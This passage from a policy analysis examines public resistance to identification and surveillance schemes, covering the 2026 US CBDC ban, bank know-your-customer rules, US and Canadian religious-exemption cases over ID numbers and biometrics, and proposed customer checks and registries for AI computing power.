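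Opposition also seems stronger when a scheme introduces something new that people can see and name. The British press called Starmer's ID the "BritCard", and nearly three million people signed a petition against it. GOV.UK One Login gained its 12 million users one public service at a time, with far less protest. REAL ID changed a licence that people already had, and for most Americans the visible change was a small star in the corner of the card when they next renewed.

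Opponents also need a way to block or change a scheme. Swiss citizens can force a national vote, and American states were able to refuse to cooperate for years. In Rwanda, an objector who spoke up was arrested. Weak resistance in a country may therefore reflect its politics more than its people's beliefs.

Opposition rarely removed the requirement to prove identity or eligibility. British employers still check the right to work, American airports still ask for ID, and British pubs still ask young customers for proof of age. Opponents mostly changed which documents people could use, who issued them and how soon the rules took effect. By analogy, an AI rule that required a check but let people choose between several kinds of proof might survive where a compulsory government "AI licence" would not. People may feel differently, though, about showing ID to ask an AI a question than about showing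 it to board a plane.

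## Digital currency and bank customer checks: what opposition has changed

In July 2026 the United States banned its central bank from issuing a digital currency, though nobody was building one. American banks still have to identify their customers and report some of them to the government, as they have for decades. Critics make much the same complaint about both, that the state has no business seeing what people do with their money, so the argument alone can't explain why they won on digital currency and mostly lost on bank checks.

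### What the American ban forbids

One section of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), which is otherwise about housing and banks, bans the Federal Reserve from issuing or creating a central bank digital currency (CBDC) or anything "substantially similar" until 31 December 2030. The ban applies whether the Federal Reserve acts directly or through a bank or other intermediary.

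The act defines a CBDC as a dollar-denominated digital asset that is US currency, is a direct liability of the Federal Reserve and is widely available to the public, according to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*. Because of the last condition, the Federal Reserve could still create a wholesale CBDC, as Ledger Insights' *Bipartisan US Housing bill bans CBDC til 2030* points out.

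The ban also exempts dollar currency that is "open, permissionless, and private" and that fully preserves the privacy of coins and banknotes. "Permissionless" means that people can use it without an operator's approval. The exemption probably gives the Federal Reserve no new power to issue digital cash. Read literally, it might cover such cash, but Crowdfund Insider's *Congressional Housing Bill Includes Central Bank Digital Currency (CBDC) Kicker* quotes a further clause, under which nothing in the section lets the Federal Reserve issue a CBDC without an act of Congress. Still, the exemption suggests that lawmakers might have accepted a digital currency as private as banknotes.

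The definition may also have a large gap. The act takes the term "digital asset" from the *GENIUS Act* (2025), a U.S. law on stablecoins, which are private digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. That law covers only value recorded on a "cryptographically secured distributed ledger", meaning a record shared across a network of computers. A digital dollar that the Federal Reserve kept in one central database would not be a digital asset in this sense, and so would not be a CBDC. The words "substantially similar" do not close the gap, because they also apply only to digital assets.

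*The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026), by Duke University lecturer Lee Reiners, describes this gap and notes that the European Central Bank is among those considering a central ledger. An earlier bill from the U.S. House of Representatives avoided the problem by defining a CBDC as any "form of digital money or monetary value" that met similar conditions. The final law may therefore not cover the design that would most easily let one institution see every payment. This matters little for now, since the Federal Reserve's leaders say they could not issue any CBDC without Congress.

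### How the ban became law

Florida passed the first state law against central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) in 2023, when Governor Ron DeSantis warned of "Big Brother's digital dollar". That August the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which conservative state legislators and businesses draft model laws, adopted one on CBDCs. ALEC's *Reject CBDCs and Protect Financial Privacy Act* opposes a CBDC and would bar state agencies from accepting or requiring payment in one.

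Gerszten (2025) reports in *The New Legal Tender Debate* that sixteen US states had passed laws aimed at central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) by 2025. Some changed the definition of money in their commercial law or denied CBDCs the status of legal tender. Others barred state agencies from accepting them or from joining Federal Reserve trials. Gerszten doubts that these laws would achieve their aim and thinks some are so broad that they could cover the ordinary reserves that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. If Congress authorised a digital dollar, federal law would probably override the state laws. Even the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for such laws, says it is unclear how the new definitions of money would work in practice.

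Donald Trump promised in January 2024 never to allow a central bank digital currency. His executive order of 23 January 2025 prohibited federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting one, ended existing work and supported private stablecoins (Baker McKenzie, *The Digital Dollar Freeze*, 2026). A later president could revoke the order, so opponents also wanted a law.

Tom Emmer, a senior House Republican, sponsored a permanent ban on a central bank digital currency (CBDC), which the House passed on 17 July 2025 by 219 votes to 210. Only two Democrats voted for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Leaders Add Central Bank Crypto Ban to Defense Policy Bill* (2025). The ban would also have stopped the Federal Reserve from studying or testing a CBDC. Republican leaders then looked for a bill the Senate would have to pass and added the ban to the annual defence bill, but negotiators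 took it out. In April 2026 the leaders attached it to a surveillance bill, according to the Office of Rep. Tom Emmer's *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate* (2026), and the Senate refused it again.

Opponents of a CBDC got a ban through the housing bill, though a weaker one. In March, 32 House Republicans complained that the Senate's text was "watered-down" because the ban would expire and the Federal Reserve could keep studying a CBDC. Cloud and Roy (2026), in *Letter on CBDC in 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, threatened to do everything they could to stop the bill unless the ban became permanent. The bill passed without that change. The Senate Banking Committee's *Section by Section for the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) says only that the provision "pauses" a CBDC.

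LegiScan's *US HB6644* (2026) gives the final votes as 85 to 5 in the Senate and 358 to 32 in the House. These majorities reflect support for a housing law, so the earlier vote of 219 to 210 is a much better measure of support for the ban. Trump called off a signing ceremony, and the act became law on 11 July without his signature.

There had been no widespread public demand for a ban. When the Cato Institute and the pollster YouGov asked Americans about a CBDC in 2023, 16% supported one, 34% opposed it and about half had no opinion. About two thirds said they would oppose one if the government could monitor people's spending. A CBDC would not necessarily allow that, so the poll is better evidence of Americans' dislike of financial surveillance than of their views on a digital dollar.

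### Was there anything to ban?

Reiners thinks opponents presented a remote possibility as an imminent threat. The government had no plan, budget or timetable for issuing a digital dollar, and no law authorised one. In a 2022 discussion paper, the Federal Reserve said it would not proceed without support from the White House and Congress. Jerome Powell, then its chair, said in 2024 that it was "nowhere near" issuing a CBDC, and a year later promised that there would not be one while he was chair. His successor, Kevin Warsh, has called a CBDC "a bad policy choice".

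The other half of Reiners's argument is that a digital dollar would compete with stablecoins, which crypto firms issue, and with bank deposits, which give banks a cheap and stable source of funds. Banks and crypto firms often fight each other, but they therefore had the same reason to oppose a digital dollar.

The list of supporters in the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 1919* fits this account, since it includes the main bank and credit union associations and several crypto groups. A spokeswoman for the credit unions said in CU Times' *CUs Back Revived Legislation Barring Feds From Issuing Central Bank Digital Currency* (2025) that a CBDC could disrupt retail deposits. But the list also includes privacy campaigners with no obvious commercial interest, such as Restore the Fourth. Reiners also accepts that a bank can have both a commercial motive and a sound argument. No church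 or ministry is on the list. Christians who connect CBDCs with prophecy may well have welcomed the ban, but its sponsors argued for it on grounds of privacy and economic freedom.

"Conspiracy theory" fairly describes some of the claims. DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. both mistook FedNow, an ordinary system for instant payments between banks, for the first stage of a digital dollar. The label is less fair to people who worried about what a future government might do. During the pandemic, some Democrats in Congress proposed giving the public digital-dollar wallets. In 2022 President Biden ordered research on a CBDC with "the highest urgency", and the Human Rights Foundation counts several Federal Reserve pilots and experiments. Reiners answers that none of this was a decision to build a CBDC.

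Legislators can ban a CBDC as a precaution, before any programme exists. The House Financial Services Committee said it wanted to prevent a future administration from using one against Americans. A system is much harder to remove once millions of people have wallets and companies have contracts to run them, so there is an advantage to acting early. The worry about function creep is another reason to do so.

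However, the precautionary argument mainly supports making the Federal Reserve get permission from Congress, which it already said it needed. The ban adds some protection against a future chair who disagrees that permission is needed, and it will bind the next president for almost two years, but a future Congress can repeal it. Precaution is also a poor reason to forbid research, since a government would need research to find out whether a private design works. The compromise that the 32 Republicans disliked therefore seems better than the bill they wanted.

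Campaigners have also exaggerated what they won. America First Policy Institute's *Save Your Bank Account Bill, Now Law* (2026) says the ban "finally puts a stop to" the government monitoring and controlling money through CBDCs, but Americans had no CBDC for the government to monitor.

### The wrong target in South Dakota

In March 2023 South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, vetoed a bill to update the state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code. The code is a set of rules for commercial transactions that states adopt in similar form so that businesses can trade across state lines. The update defined money as something a government has authorised or adopted, which excluded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin but would include a CBDC.

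In her veto letter, Noem (2023) objected that the bill would make cryptocurrency harder to use. She also feared that it would make a CBDC easier to adopt (DLA Piper, *Action on 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code*, 2023). The South Dakota Freedom Caucus (2023), a group of conservative legislators, urged colleagues to uphold the veto because the bill recognised a CBDC as money. Legislators upheld it on 27 March (Biraben, *South Dakota upholds veto of crypto regulation bill*, 2023).

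The critics described the bill's wording correctly but misunderstood its effect. A state's commercial code sets the rules for selling an asset or borrowing against it, and doesn't determine whether the Federal Reserve may issue a currency. The same bill would have given cryptocurrency owners legal protections the industry had long wanted, so the veto hurt the people Noem meant to help. The Cato Institute, which opposes a CBDC, called the changes to the code "far more benign" than they might appear. Congress later put a very similar definition of money in the GENIUS Act, which the crypto industry wanted.

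The state's bankers responded by joining the opposition to CBDCs. In *SD Bankers Association Bringing Legislation to Reject CBDCs and Protect Financial Privacy* (2023), the South Dakota Bankers Association said that the vetoed bill "did nothing to create a CBDC". The association also said that it had helped write ALEC's model law and would propose something similar in South Dakota. The state passed a law against accepting CBDCs in 2024. This was an easy concession for the bankers, who did not want a CBDC either.

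### How American banks check their customers

Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* traces the government's monitoring of illicit banking to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The Patriot Act of 2001 made banks identify their customers much more thoroughly.

Suppose a woman opens an account for her restaurant. The bank collects her name, address, date of birth and tax number, and checks them against documents or databases. It must also identify the restaurant's main owners and work out what its normal business would look like. If she later deposits $12,000 in cash in one day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, even though restaurants take a lot of cash and nobody suspects her of anything.

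If she instead deposits $9,500 on several days in a row, the bank's software will probably flag the pattern. An employee then reviews the account and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days. The bank is not allowed to tell her that it has filed one. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and investigators can search its database without a warrant. The bank may also close her account, and she may never learn why.

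Early court challenges to the Bank Secrecy Act failed. The US Supreme Court upheld the Act's main requirements in 1974. Two years later it ruled that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records, because the records belong to the bank. The Canadian judges who ruled on the frozen accounts in 2026 took a different view.

### What the checks cost and what they find

In the 2023 financial year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that complying with financial crime rules costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found more modest costs at eleven banks, which spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses on complying with the Bank Secrecy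 Act in 2018. Smaller banks tended to spend proportionally more.

Nobody has a good figure for how many reports are useful. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. Critics say the rest expose innocent people's finances for nothing, and that banks file too many because regulators punish them for missing a criminal but not for reporting a harmless customer. The $10,000 threshold makes this worse because it dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Inflation has since brought more and more ordinary transactions under a rule meant for unusually large ones.

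Defenders reply that a report can help years later, when an investigator searches for a name, without anyone contacting the bank. The US tax agency's criminal investigators say that the main suspect appeared in a related report in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. But this does not show that the report started the case or helped to solve it. With more than 20 million cash reports a year, many business owners will be in the database anyway.

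Defenders also argue that the checks deter criminals, who could use banks freely if banks asked no questions. Criminals' absence from bank records might therefore be a success that counts of reports cannot measure. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to show that the system is failing. The evidence supports keeping some checks much better than it supports the present volume of reports.

### Why the checks have survived

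Part of the explanation is that bank checks already exist. Opponents of a CBDC mostly needed Congress to do nothing, and when Congress did ban the currency, hardly anybody could show that they had lost something, because it had never been issued. Abolishing bank checks would require Congress to act, and police and prosecutors could name investigations that might suffer. Politicians who voted for abolition would also risk being blamed if a bank then failed to report a terrorist.

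Opponents stopped one expansion of the checks while it was still a proposal. In December 1998, federal regulators published a draft rule called "Know Your Customer" that would have made banks build a profile of each customer's normal transactions and sources of money. The Libertarian Party organised an online campaign against it. The regulators received more than 250,000 comments, almost all of them hostile, and withdrew the rule in March 1999. Less than three years later, after the September 11 attacks had changed what the public was willing to accept, the Patriot Act made banks identify their customers more strictly.

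Bank customer checks also draw less opposition partly because private companies do them. When a clerk asks for a passport or closes an account, the customer is likely to blame the bank, whereas a digital dollar would have carried the government's name. The secrecy of suspicious activity reports widens this difference, since people rarely campaign against a report they don't know about.

A register of company owners is a closer comparison, because it contains information that banks also collect. A 2021 law would have required most small American companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. Business groups sued, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. Banks still had to ask many of the same firms who owned them, an older duty that involved much the same intrusion as the government register.

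Business interests probably account for much of the rest. Banks complain about the cost of reporting and want fewer, simpler reports, but their associations do not campaign to abolish customer checks. Large banks have already paid for the staff and software, which any new competitor would also need. To oppose a CBDC, however, the banks supplied lobbyists and helped write model laws. The privacy argument was similar in both cases, but the financial industry fully supported it only against the CBDC.

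Stablecoins, the private alternative to a CBDC, are also subject to government control. The GENIUS Act applies the Bank Secrecy Act to stablecoin issuers and requires them to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order must specify the tokens or accounts and be open to review or appeal, which is more protection than Canadian protesters had in 2022. But a person who opposed the digital dollar because someone could freeze their money still faces that risk with a stablecoin.

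By analogy, a government register of AI computing power would be easier to defeat than a requirement that cloud companies check their customers, because the register would be new, visible and run by the state. But the cloud companies' support would matter too, because customer checks would be a new expense for an industry with many lobbyists, whereas bank checks have had half a century to become routine. ALEC, whose model law helped the campaign against CBDCs, has since written another on a "right to compute".

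## Religious exemptions from identification rules

Objectors who cannot stop an identification rule can still ask for an exemption. Some American believers have won one in court, and others have lost on similar facts. In *Cash for Christians*, Snider (2024) counts well over 150 published American cases in which the mark of the beast was a material fact. Snider works for the Pacific Justice Institute, a legal group that defends religious liberty.

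### Which laws can excuse someone

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from prohibiting the free exercise of religion. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Supreme Court often read this as requiring religious exemptions unless the government had a very strong reason to refuse. The Court changed course in *Employment Division v. Smith* in 1990, ruling that the government usually doesn't have to grant religious exemptions from a neutral rule that applies to everyone. But officials who already excuse people for individual reasons still need a strong reason to refuse a religious request.

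Congress brought back the stricter test in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) of 1993. Four years later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not impose RFRA on the states, and many states have passed their own versions. Employers have a separate duty under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

| Law | Who must obey it | What a believer can demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free exercise clause | Federal, state and local government | Usually no exemption from a neutral rule that applies to everyone |
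| RFRA | Federal government | An exemption, unless the government passes a strict test |
| State versions of RFRA | State and local government, in states that have one | Much the same as under RFRA |
| Title VII | Employers with at least 15 staff | A reasonable accommodation, unless it causes undue hardship |

Under RFRA and similar state laws, a believer must show that their religious belief is sincere and that the rule substantially burdens its practice. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest in applying the rule to that particular person, and that no less restrictive means would serve that interest.

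### Sincerity

Courts do not ask whether a religious belief is true. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner and evangelical minister in West Virginia, refused to use a hand scanner at work because he thought it would associate him with the mark of the beast. His employer gave him a letter in which the scanner's manufacturer argued from Scripture that the mark goes only on the right hand or the forehead, so scanning the left hand should be harmless. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the exchange in *U.S. Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n v. Consol Energy, Inc* (2017). The judges said that neither they nor the employer could question "the correctness or even the plausibility" of Butcher's beliefs, according to the West Virginia Record's *Fourth Circuit finds in favor of coal miner*.

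Butcher wrote to the company that the scanner was "a device leading up to that time" and did not claim that it was the mark itself, so an American court can protect someone who sees a technology only as a forerunner. His employer also asked for a letter explaining his church's opposition, but a believer does not need the church's agreement to be protected. The Greek Synod's acceptance of the personal number would therefore probably not defeat an Orthodox objector's claim in an American court.

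The belief does have to be religious. In 1979 Robert Dale Callahan went to court in California to get welfare benefits without getting a Social Security number for his infant daughter, Serena. He thought a universal number was the mark of the beast. The trial judge in *Callahan v. Woods* accepted that he was sincere but ruled that his views were not "rooted in religious belief" because they had arisen in a secular setting. An appeal court reversed that decision in 1981.

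A belief can be sincere even if the person came to it recently. Stephen Roy feared that a Social Security number would rob his younger daughter's spirit, although he and his older daughter both had numbers. He explained that he had come to this view after talking with an Abenaki chief, and nobody disputed his sincerity.

### Burden on religious practice

Stephen Roy and Karen Miller refused to give Pennsylvania a Social Security number for their two-year-old, Little Bird of the Snow. The state stopped the child's cash and medical benefits and moved to cut the family's food stamps. At trial, the judge suggested deriving a number from the sounds of her name. Roy saw "a lot of good" in the idea but still refused, because the number would be unique to her.

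On the last day of the trial, an official discovered that the girl had had a number since birth. Roy then testified that the number would rob her spirit only if it was used, and the judge ordered the government not to use it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), eight of nine justices rejected that part of the order. They reasoned that the free exercise clause protects what people do and believe, but does not let them dictate how the government keeps its records. Chief Justice Burger compared Roy's demand to a religious objection to the colour of the government's filing cabinets. He acknowledged that Roy's religion might not accept this distinction between a person's conduct and the government's.

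The ruling weakens the claims of people who believe that having a number is itself harmful, but it leaves more room for claims by those who believe it is a sin to apply for one or provide it. The government told the Court that its staff could sign the form for an applicant who refused on religious grounds, a compromise much like the one Chaplin suggested in Russia.

The justices did not settle whether Pennsylvania could withhold benefits until the parents supplied the number. Burger and two colleagues thought that attaching a condition to a benefit was much less intrusive than threatening punishment. They would have upheld any neutral condition that was a reasonable way to promote a legitimate public interest. Burger warned that under a stricter test, someone could object to filing a tax return on a Wednesday because the day is named after the god Woden. He added that "libertarians and anarchists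 will no doubt applaud this result".

Five justices thought stricter precedents governed the question, if it still needed deciding. Justice O'Connor pointed out that the lower court had found only four reported cases of religious objections to the number in welfare programmes, and that exempting so few people would hardly weaken the fight against fraud. The Court cancelled the order in Roy's favour and sent the case back.

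Kaye Beach lost her case against Oklahoma's licensing department because she did not establish the required burden on her religion. The department required a high-resolution photograph suitable for facial recognition. Beach believed that the measurements of her face would produce the "number of a man" in Revelation 13, and that joining such a system would condemn her eternally. She asked for an accommodation in March 2011, but the department refused. Without a valid licence, she was ticketed for driving and could not book a hotel room or pick up her own prescriptions.

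Beach sued under the state's version of RFRA and won in an intermediate appeal court, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Beach v. Oklahoma Dept. of Pub. Safety* (2017). The judges found no evidence that the department had curtailed her religious practice or was sharing her data internationally, as she feared. They also thought the case was moot, because she had renewed her licence at least twice under the new system before forming her objection, so the department already had her photograph and fingerprints.

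The finding about burden is hard to accept. Beach could not renew her licence without doing something she thought would damn her, and the US Supreme Court had treated similar pressure on unemployment claimants as a burden on religion. The mootness point is easier to understand, but it is harsh on anyone who learns what a system does only after enrolling.

### The state's interest and less restrictive means

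Almost any government programme serves an important purpose, so one believer's objection will look trivial beside that purpose. In *Callahan v. Woods* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, avoided this problem by asking how much it would harm the programme to exempt Callahan alone.

The government had shown that replacing Social Security numbers throughout the welfare programme would cost more than $900 million. It had offered no evidence of the cost of exempting one child, or of anyone else sharing Callahan's belief. A New York court had already allowed a father with the same belief to receive benefits for his four children without numbers, and nobody had shown that the exemption caused any trouble.

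The Ninth Circuit sent Callahan's case back and told the lower court to rule for him if the government had already had a fair chance to produce this evidence. The decision came before *Smith*, so Callahan would probably not get as far today by relying on the Constitution alone. But RFRA requires courts to consider, as the Ninth Circuit did, the effect of applying a rule to one person.

Sometimes a single exemption is too dangerous to grant. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of a Sikh sailor who wanted to be excused from wearing a helmet. The US Navy could refuse because one missing helmet would endanger the whole crew.

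Canada's Supreme Court weighed burdens and benefits differently in a case about driving licences. The Hutterites of Wilson Colony, a rural Christian community in Alberta, believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to willingly have their photographs taken. When the province ended its exemption from the photograph requirement in 2003, about 450 licences had no photograph, and members of Hutterite colonies held 56% of them. Alberta offered compromises, but each still required a photograph for its facial recognition database. The colony proposed licences without a photograph, marked as not valid for identification.

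The colony won in two lower courts but lost four to three in the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). The majority accepted that the rule limited religious freedom but thought it justified. Alberta compares photographs to make sure that each licence belongs to one person and that nobody holds two, and any exemption would weaken those checks. The majority also thought that the colony could arrange other transport, though it would have to spend some money and give up some self-sufficiency.

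Justice Abella, dissenting, noted that the exemption had lasted 29 years without evidence of harm. More than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and were not in the database either, so adding about 250 Hutterites would hardly reduce identity theft. This reasoning is close to the Ninth Circuit's approach and seems the better argument. If a government may define its aim as a database without gaps, any exemption will conflict with that aim. The court refused to rehear the case in October 2009, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Top Court Rejects Re-hearing of Alberta Hutterites Photo-ID Case* (2009).

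A federal statute that makes no exceptions can also block an exemption. In 2018 an Idaho appeal court refused to excuse a construction worker from giving a Social Security number when he applied for a contractor's licence. Snider recounts that the court held that the federal law behind the rule (42 U.S.C. § 666) demanded uniform compliance.

Legislators can grant exemptions that courts refuse. Burger wrote in Roy's case that Congress was free to excuse people with Roy's beliefs. Beach's lawsuit prompted Oklahoma legislators to consider a law accommodating objectors like her, according to The Rutherford Institute's *Oklahoma Moves to Enact Law Accommodating Religious Objections to Biometric Photo Requirement*.

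### Employers and the hand scanner

Title VII applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and workers do not have to show that the government is behind a rule. An employer must reasonably accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship" to the business.

Butcher had worked at the same mine for 37 years when his employer, Consol Energy, introduced the scanner in 2012 to record working hours. He offered to check in with his supervisor or punch a time clock. The company told him to scan his left hand or face discipline that could end in dismissal, and he retired under protest.

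A few days later Butcher learned from his union that two workers with injured hands could type their personnel numbers on a keypad instead. Consol had approved the keypad for them in the same email in which it refused him an exemption. A Consol witness said letting him use the keypad would have cost nothing.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued Consol on Butcher's behalf. In January 2015, a jury found that Consol had in effect dismissed him by refusing to accommodate his beliefs. He received $150,000 in compensatory damages and $436,860.74 for lost pay and benefits, about $587,000 in all (EEOC, *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal*, 2015). The judge also barred Consol for three years from denying religious accommodations over its hand scanners.

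The Fourth Circuit upheld the result in 2017. Consol asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that Butcher should have used the union's grievance procedure before leaving. The EEOC answered in its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2018) that this procedure did not cover religious discrimination. The Court declined to hear the appeal.

When Butcher won, many courts still followed a 1977 ruling by letting employers refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), about an evangelical postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court unanimously required employers to show that the burden would be substantial in the context of their business. The stricter test helps workers whose accommodation costs something, for example because a supervisor has to record their hours by hand. Butcher did not need it, because the keypad was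 free.

Since *Groff*, courts have continued to hear claims from employees who associate Covid-19 vaccines with the mark of the beast. Snider counts twenty such cases since 2021 and cites three rulings from 2024. The duty to accommodate is the same as for a face scan, but a vaccine mandate also raises questions about infection.

### Three hypothetical AI cases

The following cases are hypothetical, and the answers are analysis based on the rulings above.

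Suppose an insurance company requires staff to scan their faces to log in to an AI system, and a clerk refuses because she believes the scan prepares the way for the mark of the beast. Once she tells the company about the conflict, Title VII requires it to look for a reasonable alternative, such as a password with a physical security key, though it does not have to offer the one she prefers. Her case would be especially strong if the company already let colleagues log in another way when their cameras broke. The company could still win if it showed that the alternative would seriously weaken security, for example in a system that approves payments.

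In the second case, a man wants to use an AI model at home. The company that runs it checks each user's passport and face, though no law requires it to. He refuses for the same religious reason as the clerk, and the company turns him away. He probably has no claim. Title VII does not help him because he is a customer rather than an employee. RFRA and the free exercise clause restrict only the government. Anti-discrimination laws generally stop a business from refusing people because they are Christian, but this company requires the same checks of everyone.

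If Congress ordered AI companies to make the check, the man could sue the government under RFRA. The government might argue that living without one AI model is a small burden, much as the Canadian judges thought the Hutterites could find other transport. That argument would weaken if people came to need AI for their work.

His chances would then depend on the purpose of the law. If Congress wanted to keep children away from the model, he would probably have a good chance against the age check, because he could suggest other ways to prove that he is an adult. If it wanted to stop people from making biological weapons, he would probably have a poor chance of getting unrestricted access. The government could compare him to the Sikh sailor, since one unidentified user might endanger a great many people. He could still ask for a version of the model without the dangerous abilities as a less restrictive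 means.

If the law already excused business customers, the government would struggle to explain why it could not excuse him. If the company could check his name against government records without his doing anything, his claim would be much weaker under *Bowen v. Roy*. Congress could also state in the law that RFRA does not apply. If a state had ordered the check, he would need a state version of RFRA or would have to rely on the Free Exercise Clause, which offers weaker protection.

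The man holds the same belief and faces the same scan whether the company or Congress requires it. State compulsion matters because a customer can usually switch to another company, but a federal law makes every company require the scan. If the few companies with the best models all chose to require it, though, he could not get a comparable model without it, and he would still have no claim under these laws.

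### Objectors without a religious claim

Someone who refuses a federal identity check because they believe the government has no business knowing who uses AI could not sue under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA), however strongly they felt. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which excused Amish children from high school, the Supreme Court said that a philosophical rejection of society like Henry David Thoreau's would not have been enough. Employment law is slightly broader. Federal regulations treat some moral convictions as religious if people hold them as strongly as a traditional faith, but an ordinary political or privacy objection does not qualify.

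Privacy objectors have other protections. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* notes that the Privacy Act of 1974 set some limits on making people disclose the number. These limits apply regardless of a person's beliefs, but not when another federal law requires disclosure, as it did in Roy's case.

Illinois lets people sue over the unlawful collection of biometric data, and California penalises anyone who forces a person to have an identification device implanted. According to Snider, these laws and similar ones in eleven other states cover only private actors. They might therefore help the neighbour against an AI company that scanned his face unlawfully, but not against a government that did the same. The Illinois law is mainly about consent, so it probably would not require a company to serve someone who refused a scan.

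The neighbour could also argue that the federal check violates constitutional limits on searches or the right to speak anonymously. He would then have to challenge the rule itself, which is usually harder than asking for an exemption, but a victory could help many more people, as the Aadhaar ruling did in India.

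## Compute registries and customer checks by cloud providers

Customer checks by cloud providers should meet much less religious and libertarian resistance than an ID card, provided the checks apply only to customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. Those customers are nearly always companies, while the believers who go to court over identification are individuals. The main American proposal, from January 2024, did not limit the checks to customers of that size.

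### How the checks would work

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme in which cloud providers would check customers based on the total number of arithmetic operations their rented chips will perform. If a start-up wanted to rent 20,000 AI chips for five months to train a model, the provider could calculate this total without looking at the start-up's data, because it bills by the hour and knows how fast its chips are. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023.

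An order this big usually goes through the provider's sales team, so the provider can check the start-up before giving it access to any chips. The provider identifies the company and its owners, compares the details with government registers, and asks in general terms what the chips are for. For customers who approach the threshold gradually, the provider would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

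Cloud providers can count a customer's operations more easily than they can work out what the operations are for. Running a finished model for the public can take as much computing power as training a new one, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim would have providers rely on indirect signs, such as the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, and question the customer if these did not fit the stated purpose.

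The provider would keep most of these records itself and report only customers who match a high-risk profile. The profile might cover customers who are on a US sanctions list, have money of unclear origin, have strong ties to a country of concern, or request far more computing power than the best current models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end service to a customer who had broken the rules.

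A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. Egan and Heim think providers could detect this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law may restrict such cooperation between rivals.

### Registries of chips and data centres

A registry of chips or data centres records equipment instead of customers. It would show that a building in Virginia holds 50,000 AI chips, but not that a start-up is renting 20,000 of them. Customer checks by cloud providers miss companies that train models on their own chips. Egan and Heim thought such companies might have to keep similar records, though the government would probably need new legal authority to require it.

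The United States came close to having a compute registry under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 directed the government to make companies report large computing clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would track exported chips to stop smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose, for example, on-site audits or chips that confirm their location by answering a signal. Rehman objects that the audits would be only "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The requirement would apply to chips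 abroad, so it would not produce a list of American data centres.

The Senate is considering this and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

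A California bill goes further than either of these ideas. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Large AI developers would have to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems. The bill names no individual users, but it would give a state agency power over how fast the companies may advance.

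### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 export rule

The American plan to check cloud customers began on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, when he signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud providers. He wanted to stop hackers abroad from using American servers. The Biden administration published the draft rule three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

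The draft covered far more people than Egan and Heim's scheme because the identity checks applied to foreign customers of any size. A student in Nairobi renting a small server for her website would have had to identify herself, just like a laboratory renting thousands of chips. Americans might have had to prove they weren't foreign, since a provider can hardly tell without asking. Providers would also have had to report foreign transactions that could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity.

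Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the draft defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses. The draft also required audits and government approval of each provider's identification programme, with civil and criminal penalties for violations.

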